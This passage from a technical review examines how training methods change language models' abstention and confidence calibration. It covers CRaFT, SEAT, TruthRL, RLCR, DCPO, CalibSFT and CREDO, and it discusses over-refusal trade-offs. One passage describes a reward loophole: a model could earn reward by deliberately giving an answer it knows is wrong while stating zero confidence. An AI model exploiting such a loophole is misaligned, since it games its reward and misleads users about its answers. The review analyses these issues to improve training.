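| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| No training, but a prompt that allows refusal | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.6 |
| Standard self-labelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT with only the certainty filter | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% | 27.2 |
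| CRaFT with only the rehearsal filter | 62.1% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 25.0 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |

Here, CRaFT makes the model refuse more than twice as often as standard self-labelling does, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-refusal. It also makes the model more reliable, avoiding 12.0 points of wrong answers while losing 10.6 points of right ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It is also better than refusing at random, which would have lost about three right answers for every wrong one avoided.

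The same holds for most of their other results. They compared the two methods on two models and four tests, and CRaFT had the higher THS in all eight comparisons. But in every comparison except Llama 3 on Natural Questions, it also refused more often and gave fewer right answers.

The version with only the rehearsal filter is the best test of the claim about stale labels. If outdated "I don't know" labels make a model refuse too much, removing them should bring back some right answers. Instead, right answers fell in all eight comparisons with standard self-labelling, while refusals rose in seven and barely changed in the eighth. The fixed ratio of four refusals to one answer may explain this. Whenever the filter drops an "I don't know" example, another replaces it, so the model sees just as many refusals, with more consistent labels. That may make refusing easier to learn. Stale labels might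 still do harm, but this experiment can't show how much.

The filter's effect on THS is less consistent than it appears in the table. Adding it to the certainty filter raised the score in six of the eight comparisons and lowered it slightly for Llama 2 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The 34.0 in the table is also the best result from four rehearsal sizes. The other three gave 27.7 to 31.2, still well above 20.4.

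A stricter test would compare methods at the same refusal rate. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, plots the share of answerable questions that a model attempts against the share of unanswerable ones that it declines. Three models fine-tuned to abstain all moved along the existing trade-off without improving on it. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, raised its correct abstentions from 57.0% to 89.7% but attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. This is partly because its training target taught it to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it could have answered without them.

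Correcting a label may also do more than deleting it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, picked out the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the largest estimated influence on abstention in four small open models. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their responses with abstentions reliably raised abstention, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it. They tested this mainly on questions with no agreed answer, so the result doesn't bear directly on stale labels, but it suggests that CRaFT loses a useful option by discarding questions it could relabel.

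### When new facts erase abstention

CRaFT deals with changes during abstention training. Later training on other material can make a model stop abstaining even though the labels are still correct. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on new facts, some invented and some from 2025 news reports, then asked questions that neither the models' earlier training nor the new facts could answer. One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (it was Pope Francis's). Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 replied that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

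Human judges counted how often each model admitted that it didn't know. The ranges cover three sets of new facts:

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Replay, which mixes in other data | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

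Every method taught the new facts almost perfectly, so an old "I don't know" label for those facts would now be false. The same training run can therefore make some labels out of date and also stop the model from saying "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, where that label is still correct. One plausible cause of this second effect is that every example in such a run gives a confident answer about an unfamiliar name, the pattern Schulman warned about.

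SEAT freezes a random 80% of the model's weights during fine-tuning. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model if its predictions on the copy drift from those of the original model. The model can then learn a fact about one person without becoming more likely to answer questions about unfamiliar people. With Llama 3 on one set of invented facts, abstention was 63% with the penalty alone, 81% with freezing alone, and 95% with both. The models still recalled about 99% of ordinary facts, so SEAT did not just make them refuse everything.

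Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to drift in the model's hidden states. They prove that

|A(θ) − A(θ₀)| ≤ K · (average distance between h_θ(x) and h_θ₀(x))

Here A is a smooth measure of a model's tendency to abstain on unknown questions x, θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after training, h is the final hidden state, and K is a constant. Abstention can therefore collapse only if the hidden states on unknown questions change a lot, though such a change could also be harmless.

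A simpler remedy is to mix abstention examples with the new facts. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B 150 facts and varied the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50%. As the share grew, the abstention rate rose by nearly 53% and question-answering accuracy fell by 6.2%.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without teaching any facts. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on competition mathematics and tested them on problems with no solution. Refusal rates fell for every model, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset before training and 8% after.

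The reward explains much of this. A right answer earned one point, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earned zero, so a guess was always at least as good as "I don't know". In the earlier scoring rule, this corresponds to setting λ to 0, which makes the cut-off 0 as well.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They had another model, o3-mini, delete or blur a key condition in each problem, and rewarded "I don't know" on the results. The table shows refusals on UMWP and accuracy on GSM8K, whose problems are solvable:

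| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |

The 85% refusal rate is far above the 30% at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started, so the training did more than restore lost refusals, which is how Shi and colleagues describe it. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. Accuracy fell further on harder problems, by 3 to 10 points on the AMC 2023 competition.

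Accuracy on solvable problems falls as the share of unanswerable problems rises, probably because the reward then favors refusing more often. Suppose a share p of the problems is unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and its success rate on the solvable ones is s. The average reward is (1 − p)s for answering and p for refusing, so refusing is better whenever s is below p/(1 − p). This threshold is 0.11 when 10% of the problems are unanswerable, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%, where the model should refuse every problem. Real models can spot many of the unanswerable problems, so the effect is milder. When the unanswerable share went from zero to half, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

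This remedy doesn't set a target for what the model doesn't know. If a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns no reward. The tests don't cover this case either, because nobody can answer their unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located.

The refusals may also depend on the prompt. Shi and colleagues instructed the model with every question to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included a similar instruction in only half of the training prompts. When it removed the instruction from the test, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

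A later model, *Abstain-R1* (2026), was also rewarded in training for saying what information is missing. Its developers report that abstention and accuracy on answerable questions improved together during training. On *DeclineCraft*, however, its answer accuracy was 44.9%, below the 49.1% of the model it started from, although Abstain-R1's training had not included retrieved documents.

### One pipeline, stage by stage

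The makers of Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which makes it possible to see where abstention changes. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it for mathematics answers and instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues ran every checkpoint on *AbstentionBench*. Abstention here is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, and accuracy covers the answerable questions:

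| Checkpoint | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by one or two points, far less than in the mathematics experiments of Shi and colleagues. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so changes this small are weak evidence. Abstention fell far more in the two models with extra reasoning training.

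The averages also obscure a sharp drop in how often the 8B model abstained on questions that lack necessary context. Supervised fine-tuning caused the drop, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. Some of the apparent gains may come from training on similar questions, since Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies some of the test questions.

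Nearly all the questions in *AbstentionBench* that call for abstention have no definite answer as asked, so their labels stay correct at every checkpoint. A fall in abstention on these questions therefore means the model has lost the behaviour.

### Does the model still notice the gap?

If later training only suppresses the behaviour, the model should still carry some internal sign that it doesn't know. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found such a sign. Fine-tuning on question-answering data made models much less honest about what they didn't know, but it was still easy to tell known from unknown questions using the models' internal activity. Resetting selected neurons to their earlier state restored much of the lost honesty. This seems to conflict with the results of Shen and colleagues, who saw the separation between known and unknown questions disappear after fine-tuning.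 However, they looked at hidden states projected onto a few directions, and a classifier may find differences that such a projection misses.

The evidence on missing premises is more direct. Li and Gu (2026) studied reasoning models in *AbstentionOPSD*. One of their problems is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before it. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise like this in its reasoning, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

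They trained the model on that one problem for ten updates. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with an added instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. Across seven tests, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same problem with the missing rate put back brought no gain. The tests included history and graduate-level science. Ten updates on a payphone bill can't have taught the model to notice missing information in questions on those subjects, so it must have been able to do so already.

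Lost behaviour can therefore come back quickly, but restoring it with old labels is safe only if they are still true. After a run like those of Shen and colleagues, retraining on all the labels from the original checkpoint would teach the model to say it doesn't know the facts it had just learned. Even recent methods usually measure knowledge only once. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) probe the base model before fine-tuning and remove from the training answers the claims it can't recall. If a later stage of training adds facts, those measurements will be out of date for the added facts.

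## How can the target be recomputed at every training step?

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels because it doesn't need to store any. At each step the current model answers a batch of questions, a grader marks the answers, and the update uses those marks once. The updated model then answers the next batch. If it has learned the title of the Han Solo film, the grader marks its new answers correct, and "I don't know" is no longer the better-rewarded response. Whether the model abstains at the right time, or states the right confidence, depends on the reward.

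### How one update decides whether to abstain

Most of the recent studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

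Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. As before, answering pays if the success rate μ exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for λ = 3. GRPO applies this rule without calculating μ. If a group of G responses contains R right answers and W wrong ones, its average reward is (R − λW)/G. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when that average is below zero, which happens when

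R / (R + W) < λ / (1 + λ)

The left side is the share of right answers among those the model has just given, so it is a fresh estimate of the success rate. Here is what happens to "I don't know" in three groups of eight:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward and effect at λ = 1 | Average reward and effect at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +0.50, less likely | +0.25, less likely |
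| 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.25, less likely | −0.25, more likely |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −0.50, more likely | −1.75, more likely |

A question can move from the bottom row to the top row as the model improves, and the update then changes direction without anyone rewriting a label. This adds little computation because reinforcement learning already samples and grades these answers.

Eight answers are still a small sample. A model with a success rate of 0.4 gets more than half of eight answers right 17% of the time, and at λ = 1 such a group would push it towards answering. But each update draws a new group, so these errors tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas a label made once keeps its sampling error. More seriously, the update can only reinforce responses that appear in the group. If no response abstains, the update has no "I don't know" to reinforce, so developers usually tell the model in the prompt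 that it may abstain.

### Scoring that makes guessing worthwhile

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models set λ to zero, so they don't penalise wrong guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Optimising for such tests therefore encourages guessing, as the mathematics reward did in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

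Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper lists 2. They point out that if the threshold is unstated, no single imperfect model can be best for every threshold, but a model given the threshold could adapt to it.

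Models from 2025 did not adapt well when they were only told the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, questions in mathematics, medicine and science with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a 10% error rate loses an average of ten points per question, so abstaining on every question would have scored far better.

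Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on harder problems from the MATH benchmark, with a separate copy for each value of λ. They report the shares of right and wrong answers. From these, one can calculate each copy's score per 100 problems when the test itself uses a given penalty:

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
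|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost seven right answers for each wrong one removed, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is much worse than losing a right one. The researchers selected checkpoints by their reward on the same problems used for the reported results, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

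In their experiment with logic puzzles, the target moved during training. Each puzzle asks which of several people always tell the truth and which always lie. With λ = 10, a 1.7-billion-parameter model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. It continued to abstain on more than 95% of the harder ones. A plausible explanation is that the model's success rate on the easier puzzles eventually passed the cut-off of 10/11, or about 0.91. Abstention labels copied from step 80 would have kept it from answering the easier puzzles. With λ = 20, however, the model always abstained by the end of training.

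They also trained one model on a mixture of penalties, with the current penalty written in the prompt. Its behaviour changed in the right direction but only weakly, and it did not match the copies trained for a single penalty. Varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the model Kalai and colleagues envisage, which adapts fully to a stated threshold.

### TruthRL

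Factual questions are a closer test of what a model knows. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which put the cut-off at a success rate of 0.5. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. For comparison, they made R-Tuning labels by sampling 256 answers per question from the original model and marking a question "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

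| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Changing the reward for abstention from −1 to 0 halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by 3.7 points. The last column favours TruthRL because it is the score TruthRL trains for, but the separate shares also show that the change was worthwhile. When the model had to answer from memory, without the documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. R-Tuning got only 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong in that setting.

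The two methods also generalised differently. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which neither had trained on, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, while the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The original model had got 83.0% right. Larger models gained less on CRAG. The score rose by about 32 points for the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, 11 for one with 32 billion, and 8.5 for one with 70 billion.

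Two further experiments bear on whether fresh targets caused the improvement. Wei and colleagues added the stored labels to TruthRL's reward, so that on questions marked unknown, abstaining earned 1 and any other response lost 1. The score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. But this version also gives a larger reward for abstaining, and in a separate test, a reward of 0.5 for every abstention lowered the score to 34.7. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment with the same bonus and regularly updated labels.

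The second experiment varied how often the training data were refreshed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. With one fixed set of pairs, the model scored 6.8 on CRAG. When the researchers made new pairs after each round, it scored 12.9, 16.3, 28.0 and 19.0 in successive rounds. TruthRL, which samples new answers throughout training, reached 37.2. Refreshing the data helped through the third round, but the drop in the fourth shows that new data alone don't guarantee progress. TruthRL also uses a different training algorithm, so its higher score can't be attributed to fresher data alone.

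Grades recomputed at each step also have to be correct. When a simple rule-based grader replaced a language model as the judge of answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, from October 2025, samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and trains the model to keep answers from large groups and discard those from small ones. If the model says "Gimli" seven times and "Thorin" three times, it learns to keep "Gimli" and discard "Thorin", whereas one label for the whole question would treat both alike. However, a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. If it keeps saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, agreement alone would not train it to abstain.

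### A reward for stating the right confidence

The same approach works for numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, and then a confidence q. Let r be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

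r − (q − r)²

A confident right answer earns almost 1 and a confident wrong one almost −1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states q = p, so for any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by honestly stating p. That reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

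Without the correctness term, the best average reward would be −p(1 − p), and a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration left this loophole open. Some proper scoring rules leave it open even with the correctness term, as an answer with a 50% chance of being right shows:

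| Response | Squared error only | Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attempt, p = 0.5, states 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Deliberately wrong, states 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberate mistake earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. RLCR avoids this because the squared-error penalty is never more than 1, which is the reward for a right answer.

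This reward doesn't depend on any previous checkpoint. In the earlier example, a success rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, and fitting all three stored labels gave a confidence of 0.5. Under RLCR, the best confidence for the third model is 0.8 if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can, the best confidence is above 0.8 for answers that look right and below 0.8 for the others, because the reward scores each answer separately.

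Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to make the model's uncertainty vary. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
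|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR's calibration on HotpotQA is nearly perfect on average, with an ECE of 0.03, but its confidence scores are less informative about individual answers than that figure suggests. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the score of about 0.24 it would have received by always stating its overall accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

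Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding the written analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalises better than a separate classifier partly because its confidence has to keep adapting as the model improves, but they did not test this explanation separately.

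When a model states its confidence, the reader can decide whether to abstain, but this flexibility may reduce performance. Mohamadi and colleagues turned an RLCR-style model's confidence into abstentions on MATH. The model did as well as their penalty-trained models when mistakes carried no penalty, and worse when they did.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR's proof shows that the best policy is both accurate and calibrated, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two goals conflict during training. They prove this for models that are overconfident but still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Making right answers more likely raises such a model's average confidence, while calibration requires average confidence to fall, so the two updates partly oppose each other. However, their calculation of the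 calibration update treats the model's accuracy as fixed. Higher accuracy would itself bring accuracy closer to stated confidence, so the real conflict may be weaker.

Their method, DCPO, keeps the two updates apart. The correctness reward affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a second reward affects only the tokens of the confidence:

confidence reward = −|q − target|, where target = w · (share of the group that is right) + (1 − w) · r

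Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part of the target is a fresh estimate of the question's success rate, and the second part is the mark for this answer. If six of eight answers are right and w is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group average makes the target less noisy, and the individual mark lets confidence differ between answers to the same question.

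In theory, the formula can reward the wrong confidence, because it uses absolute error, which is smallest on average at the median of the possible targets, while squared error is smallest at their mean. If a model is right three times in four but can't tell which answers are right, its target is 0.875 for three quarters of its answers and 0.375 for the rest. The mean target is 0.75, which is the success rate, but the model earns the highest average reward by always stating 0.875. The proof that DCPO's confidence converges to the success rate assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

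The reported results are good all the same. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged over five benchmarks:

| Version of DCPO | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target uses only the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target uses only the answer's own mark | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Both rewards applied to all tokens | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Confidence trained off-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |

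The last row is the most direct evidence here that confidence training should use the current model's answers. Training off-policy worsened both calibration and accuracy, and Ma and colleagues think it interfered with reasoning the model had already learned.

Whether DCPO is better than RLCR is less clear. Two later studies reran both methods on the same model and the same mathematics training set, although their settings and test problems differed. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

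| Study | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

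RLCR lowered accuracy somewhat in two of the three studies and not in the third. DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR in two studies and worse calibrated in one. Even the first study's result depends on the baseline, since the model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when it didn't have to write a confidence. The gradients may conflict, but this doesn't reliably cause a large loss of accuracy.

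### Confidence values the model never tries

Wang and colleagues found a problem that affects all these methods. A model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write, and untrained models write very few different values. They sampled ten responses per question from each of three open models, and fewer than 5% of each model's responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

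Their analysis treats the confidence as a choice among a fixed set of values. If the model writes value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, and uᵢ is the average reward for that value, then the push on cᵢ is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward over all values)

A confidence value that the model rarely writes gets a small push, however good the value is. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time but writes 0.95 in 98% of responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. With the squared-error reward, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.008. If the model wrote both values equally often, the push would be 0.106, nearly 13 times as large. A group of eight responses also has an 85% chance of not including 0.3 at all. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can strengthen the push when a rare value appears in the group, but not when it is absent.

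RLCR training followed this pattern. The ECE of Qwen3-8B fell, but its confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted its confidence responses among a few common values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder benchmark, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so it was much more overconfident on the harder problems.

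Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from the original model and grade them.
2. Set each response's confidence target to the average of the question's success rate and the response's own mark of 0 or 1.
3. Draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
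4. Train the model to write the confidence on all these responses, but train it on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is right.

These are stored labels, and they start to go out of date as soon as the model changes. Here that matters less, because their main job is to get the model to use the whole scale. Reinforcement learning then corrects the numbers with fresh marks. Wang and colleagues tested the combination with five different rewards on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight of general reasoning. It lowered the average ECE in every case:

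| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 |

Average accuracy also rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on general reasoning. CalibSFT alone made the model slightly worse at ranking its general reasoning answers, lowering the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR afterwards raised it to 0.71, so the fresh marks improved the ranking in a way the stored labels had not.

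### Reading the confidence without sampling it

Fan and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by not having the model write a number at all. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, a program reads the probabilities of these two tokens and computes

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

The result, c, can be any value between 0 and 1. This readout is differentiable, so training can calculate exactly how a small change to each weight would change c and reduce the squared error (c − target)² directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. With a written number, training has to try different values and favor those that earn more reward. The target again combines the answer's mark with the accuracy of the current group, so it is still recomputed from fresh answers at each step.

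Sampling the confidence number also adds noise. If a model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, its average confidence is 0.7. Even when 0.7 is the right target, its average squared error is 0.04, the variance of the numbers it writes. The model can remove this error by always writing the same number in the same situation, but the trained models used the same few numbers almost everywhere.

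In mathematics, the readout provided 372 different thresholds for accepting answers, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. Of the most confident half of answers, 98.6% were correct with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO and 95.2% with RLCR. In the run used to test the method's components, CREDO had an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094.

CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose result differs from the model's confidence, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. Without this weighting, accuracy fell to 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's, so the readout itself does not explain the gain in accuracy.

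Fan and colleagues also calculated an average confidence from the other models' digit probabilities, without retraining them. This improved the ranking of answers but did not close the gap in calibration, which suggests that training the readout directly also matters. A practical drawback of the readout is that the confidence no longer appears in the model's text, so the software has to read the two probabilities and show the result. Neither team compared CREDO with CalibSFT, so it is unclear which works better, or whether a readout would benefit from the extra round of fine-tuning.

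### A supervised alternative

Supervised fine-tuning can also adjust to the model as it trains. SEAL, a method for training on text written by others, adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When the text doesn't match the model's knowledge, this token can take some of the probability that ordinary fine-tuning would put on the next word. For example, if the text names the Han Solo film and the model hasn't learned the title, the model can shift probability to the rejection token instead of learning to state the title with confidence. The developer doesn't have to sort the questions into known and unknown beforehand.

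This addresses Schulman's problem in the individual words that convey facts the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. But a word can be improbable for other reasons. A model that knows about Gimli may still give a low probability to the particular phrase a demonstrator uses to introduce him, and rejecting that phrase wouldn't show that the model lacks knowledge. A model may also give a high probability to a false statement. Reinforcement learning with a reliable grader avoids both mistakes because it checks whether the model's whole answer is right, regardless of wording.

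## What happens when the teacher sees more than the student?

Reinforcement learning gives each response a single score, while on-policy distillation scores every token. The student writes a response, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token, so one response provides thousands of corrections. But the student also picks up the teacher's way of stating confidence, and in a popular version of the method, the teacher has the solution in its prompt.

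### A score for every token

He, Li and Chen (2026), in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, write the score of the student's token yₜ as

score = log π_T(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_S(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. Suppose the student gives "Gimli" a probability of 0.7 and "Thorin" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.97 and 0.03. The score is +0.33 if the student writes "Gimli" and −2.30 if it writes "Thorin".

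The score here averages −0.46 over the student's own choices. This average always equals minus the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when the two agree. Raising the average therefore pulls the student towards the teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations score only the token the student wrote, while others compare the two models' probabilities for all tokens or only the most likely ones.

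As in DAgger, the student determines which states get labels, and the teacher supplies the labels. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but in self-distillation it is the same model as the student, with extra text z, called privileged context, in its prompt. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the teacher and student share weights, every difference between them comes from their prompts.

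### An open-book confidence

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang et al.) studies two such methods. In SDFT, the teacher's prompt contains a reference response from the dataset. In SDPO, it contains a correct response that the model wrote in the current batch. Distillation also applies to the confidence line that ends every response. The example in SDFT's tool-use prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher gives "1.0" a high probability at the same point in the student's response.

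Zhang and colleagues explain the harm with three propositions. As before, μ(x) is the student's success rate, and μ_T(x, z) is the probability of success given the extra text as well.

1. If z carries information about correctness that x does not, no function of x alone can equal μ_T(x, z). The best prediction of it from x, measured by squared error, is μ(x).
2. If z carries information about the response, the teacher's responses vary less on average than responses based on x alone.
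3. If developers choose contexts because they help, the teacher's average success is higher than μ(x).

The first and third look contradictory. If the student's success rate is the best prediction of the teacher's, the teacher's can't be higher on average. Both are correct, but they average over different contexts. The proof of the first uses the law of total expectation,

E[μ_T(x, z) | x] = μ(x)

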